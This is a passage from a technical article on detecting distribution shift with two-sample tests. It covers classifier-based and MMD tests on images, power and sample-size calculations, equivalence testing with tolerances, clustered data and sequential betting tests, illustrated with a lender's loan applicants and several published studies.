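| Domain classifier, binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
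| PCA, MMD | 15% | 38% | 55% | – |
| Random projection, MMD | 12% | 31% | 54% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Trained autoencoder, MMD | 18% | 38% | 59% | – |
| Model's class probabilities, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |

KS tests on the model's class probabilities did best overall. They detected nearly as many shifts with 1,000 images as KS tests on raw pixels did with 10,000. The smaller Bonferroni correction, for ten tests instead of 784 or 3,072, explains only part of this, because by the KS formula it reduces the number of images needed by at most half. The rest must come from what the probabilities measure, since a model trained to recognize objects responds to changes in shape and sharpness that are spread thinly over thousands of pixels.

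Reducing the dimension was not enough by itself. With KS tests, PCA detected shifts no better than raw pixels at 100 or 1,000 images and did worse at 10,000, where the information it discarded mattered more than the noise it removed. PCA kept about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but evidently a smaller share of some shifts. Reduction helped MMD more in small samples. With 100 images, the untrained autoencoder raised MMD's detection rate from 28% to 43%.

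Replacing the ten probabilities with the single most likely class cut the detection rate at 100 images from 47% to 22%. An image whose probability of being a six falls from 99% to 60% still counts as a six, so the predicted-class test misses any loss of confidence that doesn't change the prediction. The domain classifier did poorly on small samples because it had to learn the difference from only half the images, but it outperformed the predicted-class test from 200 images onward.

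These averages depend on which shifts Rabanser and colleagues chose. The next table breaks down the results for KS tests on the class probabilities. Image changes combine rotating, moving and zooming in, and adversarial changes are small changes designed to make a model misclassify an image.

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
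| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small image changes | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium image changes | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Large image changes | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Some or all of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium image changes and one class reduced | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Only one class left, with medium image changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

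Each figure appears to come from 30 runs (two datasets, three shares of affected images and five splits), so its standard error can be as high as nine percentage points.

Removing images from one class is a label shift, the case that the theory covers, yet the tests rarely detected it in small samples. Each class makes up about 10% of the images, so even removing a whole class produces a gap of only about 0.10 in the cumulative curve for that class's probability. With 100 current images and ten tests, the KS critical value is at least 0.17. With 10,000 images it is about 0.02, which is low enough to detect the removal of half or all of the class but not of a tenth. Detecting two of the three versions would be close to the observed 70%. Under label shift, the outputs are guaranteed to contain some evidence of the shift, but the amount may be tiny.

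Shifts that affected few images were also hard to find. With 100 images, the tests on class probabilities detected 64% of shifts that affected every image and only 25% of those that affected a tenth of the images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers in such cases. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls this sample-level detection, as opposed to window-level detection, which compares whole batches.

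The study also included a more natural shift, using COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. The tests correctly found no shift when Rabanser and colleagues split the photographs at random, and detected a shift when the reference photographs came from one half of each object's full turn and the current photographs from the other half.

### Later evidence from medical images and text

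More recent studies often use embeddings, the vectors that a large pretrained network produces for an image or a text. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) compares two collections of skin images, HAM10000 and PAD-UFES-20, using embeddings from three networks. A linear classifier identified which collection an image came from with a balanced accuracy of 99.1% to 99.8%. The formula in the previous section then gives a total variation of at least 0.98 between the collections.

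The same comparison shows how much a distance depends on the representation. For each PAD-UFES-20 image, the study measured the typical distance to its ten nearest HAM10000 images. The median was 5.5 times as large as for held-out HAM10000 images with one network but only 2.1 times as large with another, although the classifier separated the collections almost perfectly with both. A lender who switches representations therefore has to set a new alarm threshold.

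*MID* (2026) deals with this by comparing every distance with one from a held-out sample. It measures a divergence between compressed versions of medical scans, with 1,105 CT scans of abdominal organs as the reference. A held-out set of 123 CT scans from the same source scored 0.011, and MRI scans of the same organs scored 0.278, more than 20 times as much. The baseline is useful, but a person could tell CT from MRI at a glance. Like the comparison of skin images, this result shows that embeddings preserve large shifts but provides little evidence about small ones.

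Zakharov and colleagues studied a subtler difference, between scientific abstracts written by people and by GPT-4. They converted the abstracts into embeddings, and most of the tests they compared detected the difference reliably with moderate sample sizes, even though both sets were fluent and on similar subjects.

Embeddings may be easier to test than their length suggests, because their coordinates are strongly related. In the skin study, most of the variation was spread over the equivalent of 38 to 48 directions. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) examines embeddings of newsgroup posts with 384 coordinates each. An estimate based on distances between neighbors suggests that the posts vary in only about eight ways, but PCA needs 160 components to capture 90% of the variance. Both can be true if the points lie on a curved surface, just as a sheet of paper is still two-dimensional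 when rolled up. Keeping only 32 principal components, as in *Failing Loudly*, would discard much of the variation.

The newsgroup study also tested what happens when a summary omits the property that changes. It altered the embeddings without changing their covariance matrix, then measured how well several detectors separated altered from unaltered batches. A detector that tracked only the covariance matrix had an AUC of 0.66. One that used distances to nearest neighbors reached 0.91, and one that measured kurtosis, the heaviness of the tails, separated the batches perfectly.

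## What do very small and very large samples do to the verdict?

Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, and the average income of a lender's applicants rises by $6,000. With 100 applicants in each sample, a test of means misses this rise about 71% of the time. With a million in each sample, the same test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of only $120. The lender therefore learns little from a result of "significant" or "not significant" without knowing the sample sizes.

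### Power for one feature

Let δ be the change in a feature's mean divided by its standard deviation, so a rise of $6,000 is δ = 0.2. The power of a test of means is approximately

Φ( δ / √(1/n + 1/m) − z )

where z is the critical value, 1.96 at the 0.05 level. For two samples of equal size and 80% power, this gives

n = 2 (z + 0.84)² / δ²

With δ = 0.2, the lender needs about 390 applicants in each sample. In *A Power Primer* (1992), Cohen calls a difference of this size small and lists the sample sizes that eight standard tests need for 80% power. If the lender tests 100 features with a Bonferroni correction, z rises to 3.48 and each sample needs about 930 applicants.

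The reference sample is often much larger than the current one. If it is so large that 1/n is negligible, the lender needs only about 200 current applicants to test one feature, or 470 with the correction for testing 100 features. Adding more reference data can't reduce these numbers further.

### What a non-significant result means

Failing to reject doesn't show that the distribution is stable, because the sample may be too small to detect a shift. *How big a sample do I need*, a textbook chapter on power, uses the example of a study of children's vocabulary with ten families in each group. The p-value is 0.23, although earlier research suggests a real effect. With groups that small, a test of means reaches 80% power only if the means differ by at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

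The smallest detectable shift is the smallest change that a test can detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For a test of means at 80% power, it is (z + 0.84) √(1/n + 1/m) standard deviations.

| Observations in each sample | One feature | 100 features, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

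The lender should report this number beside every non-rejection. With 100 applicants in each sample, "we found no change in average income" is less reassuring once readers know that the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was $12,000 or more.

The power calculation should use a shift that the lender chose beforehand, not the difference observed in the data, because power computed from the observed difference only restates the p-value. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%.

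A confidence interval uses the observed difference to show which changes are compatible with the data. If average income is $1,500 higher in the current sample, with 100 applicants in each, the 95% interval runs from a fall of $6,800 to a rise of $9,800.

Small samples also make significant results less trustworthy. With 100 applicants in each sample, the observed difference has to reach about $8,300 to be significant. If the true rise is $6,000, every significant estimate in the right direction is too high, and these estimates average about $11,000.

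Small samples also increase the share of flagged features that are false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 features have shifted by 0.2 standard deviations and the lender doesn't correct for multiple testing. With 100 applicants per sample, the tests will flag about three of the ten shifted features, along with four or five that haven't shifted. With 390 applicants per sample, they will flag about eight of the ten and still produce four or five false alarms.

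### False alarm rates in small samples

Low power is a separate problem from an inaccurate false alarm rate. Permutation tests and exact tests keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level however few observations there are, provided the observations are exchangeable when nothing has changed. Other tests use thresholds based on approximations that become accurate only as the samples grow.

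| Comparison | Valid at any sample size | Large-sample approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical feature | Exact KS test, permutation test | KS critical value formula |
| Categories or bins | Fisher's exact test, permutation test | Chi-squared thresholds for Pearson's test and PSI |
| Accuracy of a classifier on held-out data | Exact binomial test, permutation test | Normal approximation |
| All features, with MMD | Permutation test | Normal approximation for the fast version that compares only some of the pairs |

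The sample size the approximation needs depends on the statistic. Potgieter and colleagues simulated PSI and Pearson's statistic with five categories, known reference shares and 20 to 1,000 current observations. The mean of PSI differed from its large-sample value by up to 8%, and its variance by up to 30%. For Pearson's statistic, the large-sample mean was accurate even in the smallest samples, and the large-sample variance was accurate from about 50 observations. Pearson's test is therefore safer for a small portfolio if the lender uses chi-squared thresholds.

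A permutation test fixes the threshold but adds no information, and with very few observations it can't reject at all.

### How many observations do fine bins need?

For distributions over k categories, there is a limit on how well any test can do. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, prove that the number of observations needed from each distribution is, up to a constant factor,

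max( k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), k^(1/2) / ε² )

Here ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, which is twice the total variation. With this many observations, their test gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time if the distributions are identical or at least ε apart. The theorem does not specify the constant, so the formula shows how the required sample size grows but not its exact value.

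The table applies it to a total variation distance of 0.1, or ε = 0.2. The last column gives the approximate sample size for Pearson's chi-squared test at the 0.05 level, assuming the bins have equal probabilities in the reference distribution and half of them gain the probability that the other half lose.

| Bins | Formula, without the constant | Pearson's test, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 | 780 |
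| 100 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 855 | 5,800 |

Increasing the number of bins from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the required sample size by about 11 in the formula and 7 for Pearson's test. Finer bins help only if they capture much more of the shift. In this example, the shift is easier to detect with 100 bins than with 10 only if the total variation rises from 0.1 to more than about 0.16.

Combining features into one variable multiplies their numbers of categories, so five features with ten bins each produce 100,000 combinations. The formula then gives a sample size of about 18,400. Estimating every share accurately would take far more data, because the amount needed is proportional to the number of categories, k.

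The test that achieves this limit is close to Pearson's. If X and Y are the counts of a category in two samples of about the same size, its statistic is

Z = Σ ((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

With equal sample sizes, Z is Pearson's X² minus the number of categories that occur in the pooled data. Shuffling the labels does not change that number, so a permutation test gives the same p-value with either statistic. A category that occurs only once adds nothing to Z, so all the evidence comes from categories that occur at least twice.

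A large shift can go undetected when it is spread over many rare categories. A theorem by Paul Valiant, presented in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010), shows that if the sample size grows more slowly than k^(2/3), where k is the number of categories, no test can reliably detect even a total variation distance of one half. For a million categories, k^(2/3) is 10,000. The proof uses two distributions that give the same probabilities to a set of common categories and differ only in the rare ones. Few rare categories occur twice in such small samples, and chance repeats of the common ones mask the few that do.

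### Significant differences in a cancer registry

With enough data, a test will detect any real difference that its statistic can measure, however small. In *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared patients in SEER, a US cancer registry, between pairs of years drawn from 2000 and 2015 to 2020. Each year had about 240,000 to 310,000 cases. Chi-squared tests found significant differences in age, sex or cancer site in most comparisons, even after Bonferroni correction.

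They also calculated Cramér's V, which for two samples is √(X²/N), where N is the total number of cases. It is 0 when the observed shares are identical and 1 when the samples have no category in common. For the significant comparisons, V ranged from less than 0.01 to 0.09. Lu and colleagues concluded that the significant results were "likely type-I error caused by our large sample".

A type I error is a rejection when nothing has changed. A valid test at the 0.05 level makes this error at most 5% of the time, whether it has 500 cases or 500,000. A larger sample gives the test more power to detect small real differences, and a rejection due to such a difference is not a type I error.

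For example, men made up 47.26% of cases in 2015 and 47.75% in 2016. The difference is 3.7 standard errors, which would occur only about once in 4,500 comparisons if the underlying share had stayed the same. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 0.23 to 0.75 percentage points, and Cramér's V is only 0.005. The share of men probably rose, but by less than one percentage point.

Lu and colleagues recommend PSI because, in their results, it separated 2000 from the later years but did not separate consecutive years. However, they entered percentages into the formula instead of shares, which multiplies PSI by 100. Their highest value, 2.96 for age in 2000 compared with 2016, is about 0.03 on the usual scale, so none of their comparisons reaches the 0.10 threshold.

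The change in age may still be important despite the low value. About 7.7% of patients would have to move to another age group to turn the 2000 distribution into the 2016 one. That could matter a great deal to a hospital planning services for patients in their sixties.

### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

An effect size measures how large a difference is, regardless of how certain we are that it exists. For a numerical feature, the usual choice is the standardized mean difference, the δ used above. For a yes/no feature, it is the difference between the two shares divided by the standard deviation. This effect size is about 0.01 for the change in the share of men.

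*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration, judged covariate shift by comparing each input between the first and last year of a period. It flagged inputs that changed by at least 0.1 standard deviations, as well as inputs whose odds ratios showed a strong effect on the model's predictions. The researchers then retrained the model without the flagged inputs to see how much they had contributed to the drift in performance.

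Cramér's V is less suitable for comparing months, because it depends on the ratio of the sample sizes, n and m. For small shifts, V² is approximately PSI × nm/(n + m)². A PSI of 0.10 gives a V of 0.16 if the samples are equally large, but only 0.03 if the reference sample is 100 times as large as the current one. Total variation and PSI avoid this problem, although PSI is biased in small samples.

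An effect size needs a confidence interval, because a small sample can produce a large effect by chance. The table shows how the lender could use this interval after deciding that changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations are acceptable.

| Observations in each sample | Observed change | 95% interval | Ordinary test | Conclusion with a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.23 to 0.33 | Not significant | Undecided |
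| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | Significant | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.39 | Significant | Too large |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Significant | Acceptable |

The ordinary test gives its only reassuring result in the first row, where the data say least.

### Tests with a tolerance

A test can also include the tolerance in its null hypothesis. The choice of null hypothesis decides who benefits when data are scarce.

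| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | Usual outcome with too little data |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | There is some difference | No alarm |
| The difference is at most the tolerance | The shift is too large | No alarm |
| The difference is at least the tolerance | The distribution is stable enough | The lender can't declare stability |

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance*, test whether a difference exceeds a tolerance, using a version of MMD. They found that pairs of distributions with the same MMD² can be unequally easy to tell apart. The same gap is easier to detect when observations within each distribution resemble one another closely. For a Gaussian kernel, their measure is

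NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − E k(r, r′) − E k(c, c′))

where r and r′ are independent draws from P, and c and c′ from Q. It lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier example where income and loan size became correlated, it is 0.051/3.25, or about 0.016.

A permutation test does not work here. Shuffling shows how the statistic behaves when P = Q, but the null hypothesis now allows P and Q to differ, so the observations need not be exchangeable. Zhou, Peng and colleagues instead assume the worst acceptable case, a distance exactly equal to the tolerance, and use a normal approximation to set the threshold:

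tolerance + 1.645 × (standard error of the estimate)

The bound on the sample size is proportional to 1/(distance − tolerance)², so a shift only slightly above the tolerance is very hard to detect. Halving the excess over the tolerance quadruples the bound.

One suggested way to choose the tolerance is to measure the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. For example, a lender could use two past quarters in which its model worked well. The samples from those quarters should be large, because the test treats the tolerance as exact.

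They tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2, a later test set for it. They sorted the 1,000 classes by how much a model's average confidence differed between the two collections, divided them into ten groups, and used one group with a middling difference to set the tolerance. With samples of 150 images, the test rejected about 5% of the time or less for groups with smaller differences, and more often for groups with larger ones. In other experiments with ImageNet variants and 500 to 2,000 images, the false alarm rate was between 2.7% and 5.2%. The test's average power was at most about three percentage points higher than that of ordinary MMD when both used the same kernel.

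To support a claim of stability, the lender needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance. For a single mean, the standard method consists of two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the tolerance and one against a fall as large. At the 0.05 level, this means checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the tolerance. With 100 applicants in each sample, the interval extends 0.23 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit within a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lender needs about 1,700 applicants in each sample for an 80% chance of confirming stability when nothing has changed.

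Liu and Gandy (2026) extend this to whole distributions in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. Their more cautious test uses the fact that the true MMD can't exceed the observed MMD plus each sample's distance from the distribution it came from. They estimate those two distances by resampling each sample, and conclude that the distributions are equivalent only if the observed MMD plus a 95% allowance for those distances is below the tolerance.

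A normal approximation had more power, but it led to false findings of equivalence too often when the true distance equaled a small tolerance, because the estimate of MMD² is far from normally distributed when the true distance is near zero. The resampling version kept this error under control in simulations and on images of handwritten digits.

A test that must accept small differences can need many more observations when there are many categories. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) works out how many more. Suppose the lender wants to accept a total variation of up to 0.05 and detect 0.1 or more. Leaving out constants again, with ten bins this tolerance adds at most about 63 observations to the 79 in the earlier table. With 1,000 bins, it adds between roughly 900 and 6,250 to the 855.

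### Who should choose the tolerance?

Liu and Gandy propose calculating the tolerance from the data. They use the smallest value that gives the test a chosen power, such as 80%, to declare equivalence when the true distance is zero or below some small limit. This tolerance is a useful measure of what the sample can establish, but a poor definition of acceptable change. A tiny sample gives a large tolerance, so even a serious shift may pass. If the limit is zero, the tolerance shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, so with a very large sample the lender will again fail the test because of a trivial difference.

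The person responsible for the model's decisions should choose the tolerance before seeing the current data. At a bank this is usually a risk manager, and in a clinical trial a regulator may already have set a limit. The statistician's job is to say whether the available sample is enough to test it.

The choice of tolerance should depend on consequences, such as how much an unnecessary rebuild would cost, how much harm a missed shift would do, or how much the shift would raise the model's error. Inputs that strongly influence the model should have narrower tolerances than those it barely uses.

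For risk grades, Potgieter and colleagues show how to convert a tolerance into money. If no grade's share changes by more than δ, now measured as a share of all borrowers, the portfolio's expected default rate changes by at most δ times the sum of the grades' default rates. Suppose five grades have default rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, which add up to 30%. A tolerance of two percentage points per grade then limits the change in the expected default rate to 0.6 percentage points. On a portfolio of $100 million in equal loans, that is at most $600,000 more in defaulted loans. The calculation assumes the default rate within each grade has stayed the same, which the lender can't check from the inputs alone.

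## What goes wrong when the data are not independent random samples?

The thresholds in the previous sections assume that every applicant is an independent draw and that the lender collected both samples the same way and runs the test only once. In practice, loans come in clusters, one day's applicants differ from a whole year's, and monitoring software repeats the test every day. Any of these can trigger an alarm when nothing has changed.

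### Clusters and the design effect

Suppose each sample has 1,000 applicants from 100 employers, ten from each, and no employer appears in both samples. Colleagues tend to have similar incomes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the incomes of two applicants with the same employer. With k applicants per cluster, the variance of the average income is larger than it would be for independent applicants by a factor called the design effect:

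design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000/2.8, or about 357, meaning that the sample estimates average income only as precisely as 357 independent applicants would. A test that ignores the clusters uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of √2.8, or 1.67. Its threshold of 1.96 standard errors is only 1.17 correct standard errors, so the false alarm rate is 24% instead of 5%.

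| Applicants per cluster | Correlation within clusters | Design effect | Effective size of a sample of 1,000 | False alarm rate at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 500 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 690 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 357 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 168 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 48 | 67% |

The first row describes a lender whose customers all apply twice and report the same income both times.

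A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Doubling the number of employers doesn't change the design effect, so the false alarm rate stays the same. Adding applicants from the same 100 employers cannot raise the effective sample size above 100/0.2, or 500. An ordinary permutation test also fails, because shuffling individuals spreads each employer's applicants over both samples and makes the differences between the shuffled samples too small.

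If the same employers appear in both samples, the test instead raises too few false alarms. An employer that pays well raises both averages, so its effect cancels out when they are compared. With ten applicants from each of the same 100 employers in both samples, the false alarm rate falls to 2.8%, and the test misses shifts that a comparison within each employer would detect.

Measurements taken close together in time are also correlated. If the correlation shrinks by a factor φ with each time step, the design effect for a long series is about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). For a sensor that takes a reading every minute, with φ = 0.9, the design effect is 19, so a day's 1,440 readings contain as much information about the mean as 76 independent ones.

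### Testing by cluster and shuffling in blocks

The simplest remedy is to use one number per cluster. The lender can average the incomes at each employer and run a test of means comparing the 100 averages in one sample with the 100 in the other. To compare whole distributions, the lender can pick one applicant at random from each employer and run any of the earlier tests, although this discards 90% of the data.

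A cluster permutation test keeps all the data. It shuffles whole employers, with all their applicants, between the samples and recomputes the statistic from the individual applicants each time. This works with KS or MMD, and with a classifier if its training and test sets also keep each employer's applicants together. In the example, the smallest rise in average income that a test can detect with 80% power is about 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for 1,000 independent applicants.

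The number of clusters limits how small the p-value can be. With only three branches in each sample, a difference in means can't have a p-value below 0.10, however many customers each branch has. The clusters must also be exchangeable. Applicants are not exchangeable when a lender compares a year's data with one day's, because frequent applicants have several records in the year's data and are also more likely than others to appear on the day. It is better to treat each day as a cluster and check whether the new day is unusual among past days.

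For data in time order, the lender can cut the series into blocks longer than the correlation lasts and shuffle the blocks. Longer blocks leave less correlation between neighboring blocks but allow fewer shuffles. If each block is a week, with eight reference weeks and four current weeks, there are 495 ways to choose which four count as current, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.002.

Block shuffling is only approximately valid, because the current weeks are consecutive while most shuffles pick scattered ones. If incomes rise and fall slowly over several months, four consecutive weeks usually differ more from the rest than four scattered weeks do. The lender can instead compare the latest four weeks with earlier four-week stretches. To get a p-value as low as 0.05, the lender needs at least 19 earlier stretches that don't overlap, or about a year and a half of data.

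### Samples collected under different conditions

Suppose self-employed people make up 30% of a lender's applicants on weekdays and 50% at weekends, so their share over a year is 35.7%. With 1,000 applicants a day, their share on a typical Saturday is 9.4 standard errors above the yearly share, and on a typical Tuesday it is 3.8 below. A test against the year's data would raise an alarm almost every day, even if this weekly pattern never changed.

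In this case the lender can compare Saturdays with Saturdays. That is harder when the conditions vary continuously, like the weather, or when several of them change at once. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, propose a test for such cases. The analyst records a context for each observation, such as the time of day or the type of customer, and the test looks only for changes that a different mix of contexts can't explain. It works as follows:

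1. Set aside a quarter of the current contexts. For each of these, compute a version of MMD² that gives most weight to reference and current observations with similar contexts, and average the results.
2. Train a classifier to estimate e(c), the probability that an observation with context c belongs to the current sample.
3. Relabel every observation at random, calling it "current" with probability e(c), and compute the statistic again.
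4. Repeat the relabeling, for example 100 times, and find how often the statistic exceeds the actual one.

If the context is the day of the week and the current batch comes from a Saturday, e(c) is zero for the other six days. Only Saturday applicants can then move between the samples, so the procedure compares Saturday applicants only with other Saturday applicants.

In one simulation, each observation was its context plus random noise, and the contexts were half as spread out in the current sample as in the reference sample. The relation between context and observation stayed the same. With 1,000 observations in each sample, the ordinary MMD test rejected at the 0.05 level in at least about 96% of runs. The context-aware test's p-values were consistent with a uniform distribution, as expected when this relation does not change.

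Cobb and Van Looveren also tried the more obvious remedy of picking reference observations whose contexts match the current ones. This controlled false alarms fairly well with a single context variable, but it had less power because it still compared observations from different contexts. It failed when the context was a model's predicted probabilities for six groups of images. The context-aware test remained accurate in that case, and it was more powerful than ordinary MMD when only one or two of the six groups had changed.

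The test assumes that observations are independent given their contexts, and that the classifier estimates e(c) well. Every current context must also occur in the reference data, so the test can't be used for a lender's first week in a new country. The choice of context also determines which shifts the test can detect. If the context is the type of customer, a surge in self-employed applicants won't trigger an alarm, although it is a covariate shift and may matter to the lender.

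A reference sample can also become out of date. In Solozobov's study of Lending Club loans, ordinary change over the years pushed a combined severity score to its maximum in the later periods, so the score could no longer reflect the added noise, although the underlying PSI values still did. Moving the reference sample forward in time avoids this, but it can miss a slow shift because the reference data shift too.

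### The Trendyol study

Pullu and colleagues ran into a sampling problem when they compared five tests on a table of about 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Of the table's 158 numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros. The researchers used the other ten, three of which were identifiers, and added an artificial yes/no label as an eleventh.

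Each row describes a collection of products. At first, the label was "yes" if the collection had any visual similarity to the item it was built around. To inject drift, the researchers made the label of some rows depend on text similarity instead. They didn't change the features, so this changed the relation between features and label and was not a covariate shift. It also changed how often the label was "yes". The tests could respond to the drift only because the label was one of the 11 columns.

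The researchers divided the data into 50 windows of about 2.75 million rows each, with drift starting in the 30th. The drift was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring, and either strong (changing 5.2% to 10.3% of all labels) or weak (changing 0.3% to 0.6%). The table shows the share of windows with an alarm.

| Test | Windows with strong drift | Windows with weak drift | Windows without drift |
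|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each column, Bonferroni | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KS on random projections | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact MMD on subsamples | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| MMD with random Fourier features | 80.4% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

The KS test on each column failed because the identifier columns triggered an alarm in every window. The test compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each window, which gives a critical value of about 0.02 after the Bonferroni correction. The KS distance for identifier columns was about 0.20 whether or not there was drift. Drift produced a distance of about 0.06 for the label, so the test could probably have detected strong drift without the identifier columns.

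Pullu and colleagues could not tell whether the alarms were caused by the sampling or by the number of distinct identifiers, which was 5.9 million in one column. The number of identifiers can't be the whole explanation, because the KS test keeps its false alarm rate for independent draws from one distribution, however many distinct values a column has. The two other tests that relied on the first few thousand rows also raised alarms almost everywhere. The obvious precautions are to draw rows at random from both tables and to leave identifiers out.

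MMD with random Fourier features used every row of each window and 100,000 reference rows, and took under three seconds per window. Its 3.2% false alarm rate comes entirely from the 26th window, which triggered an alarm in all eight scenarios. Collections in that window were on average 19% larger than those in the reference data and 11% to 13% less similar to the items they were built around. The alarms counted as false were therefore detecting a real difference in the features.

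That window also influenced the alarm threshold. Pullu and colleagues set the threshold near the 99th percentile of the statistic in the 29 windows before the drift in one scenario, which was about 15 times the average. This helps explain why the test missed weak drift. In a fully affected window, weak drift raised the share of "yes" labels from about 22.0% to 22.5%. With 100,000 randomly drawn reference rows, that is about four standard errors, so a simple test of the label could detect it.

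The sliced Wasserstein test used a fixed threshold of 0.05, which in a separate experiment with images produced false alarms in at least half of the comparisons without a shift. The detection rates are also uncertain, because each scenario ran only once. For sudden strong drift, the random-feature MMD test raised an alarm in 20 of 21 windows, which gives a 95% interval of 77% to 99% for its detection rate.

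### Testing every day

If a lender runs an independent test at the 0.05 level every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the average number is 1.5. If the lender instead adds each day's applicants to a growing current sample and tests it again, successive tests share most of their data, so false alarms build up more slowly. The chance of at least one is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests, but it approaches 100% as testing continues indefinitely.

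An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below the chosen level α, however many times the analyst tests the data. One way to build such a test is to use a stricter level each time. Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give the example of level 6α/(π²t²) for test number t, because these levels add up to α over an unlimited number of tests. With α = 0.05 and one test a day, a difference in means must reach 4.1 standard errors on day 30 and 5.2 on day 365 to raise an alarm.

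Many recent tests use betting instead, an approach that *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) calls a blueprint for anytime-valid tests. The analyst starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. Without a shift, the wealth can't grow on average, so a large fortune is evidence of a shift. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

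P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose a gambler stops when their wealth reaches 20. In a fair game the average final wealth is at most 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability p, the average is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

The lender can bet on a classifier's predictions. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next applicant comes from the reference sample or the current one, and the classifier predicts which. The lender stakes a fraction λ of the wealth on each prediction, which multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ if the prediction is right and by 1 − λ if it is wrong. With no shift, each prediction has a 50% chance of being right, so the average multiplier is 1. If the classifier is right 58% of the time, the best λ is 0.16, and the wealth takes about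 240 applicants on average to reach 20. The accuracy test needs about as many applicants for 80% power when the lender fixes the sample size in advance.

Stakes that are too high can keep the test from detecting a real shift. With the same classifier and a stake of 0.5, the wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per applicant. Some early tests bet as if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) adjusts the stake to how well the classifier has predicted so far, which lets the test detect shifts under much weaker assumptions. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) replaces the classifier with an estimate of the MMD witness function, which shows where the current sample has too many or too few observations.

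### Shifts that start late

A betting test can be slow to detect a shift that starts long after monitoring begins. With a constant stake of 0.16, the lender's wealth typically falls to about two millionths after 1,000 applicants without a shift. If the shift starts then, it takes about 1,240 more applicants for the wealth to reach 20, instead of the 240 it would take if the shift were present from the start. Adjusting the stake limits these losses, because the lender bets little while the classifier does no better than chance.

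For this reason, Jang and colleagues chose not to use an anytime-valid test. At each step, their method draws a reference case and receives a current one, and a classifier predicts the source of both before it trains on them. Every case is thus used for both testing and training, without a separate held-out set. The method raises an alarm when the accuracy over a recent window differs significantly from 50%, according to an exact binomial interval. It assumes the cases are independent, and it limits the false alarm rate of each check, not of all checks together. At the 1% level, with a check after every ten images, this allows an average of one false alarm per 1,000 images.

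In one experiment, the reference images showed 60 breeds of dog and the shifted images showed 60 others. The table gives the number of shifted images that each method needed to raise an alarm in 80% of runs, for a sudden shift and for one that grew in four steps. The last column shows the highest false alarm rate per check measured in either scenario.

| Method | Sudden shift | Gradual shift | False alarm rate |
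|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | 190 | 620 | 0.8% |
| The same, testing only on every second case | 720 | Not reached | 0.4% |
| Deep kernel | 180 | 790 | 3.3% |
| Conformal martingale | 660 | Not reached | 0.3% |
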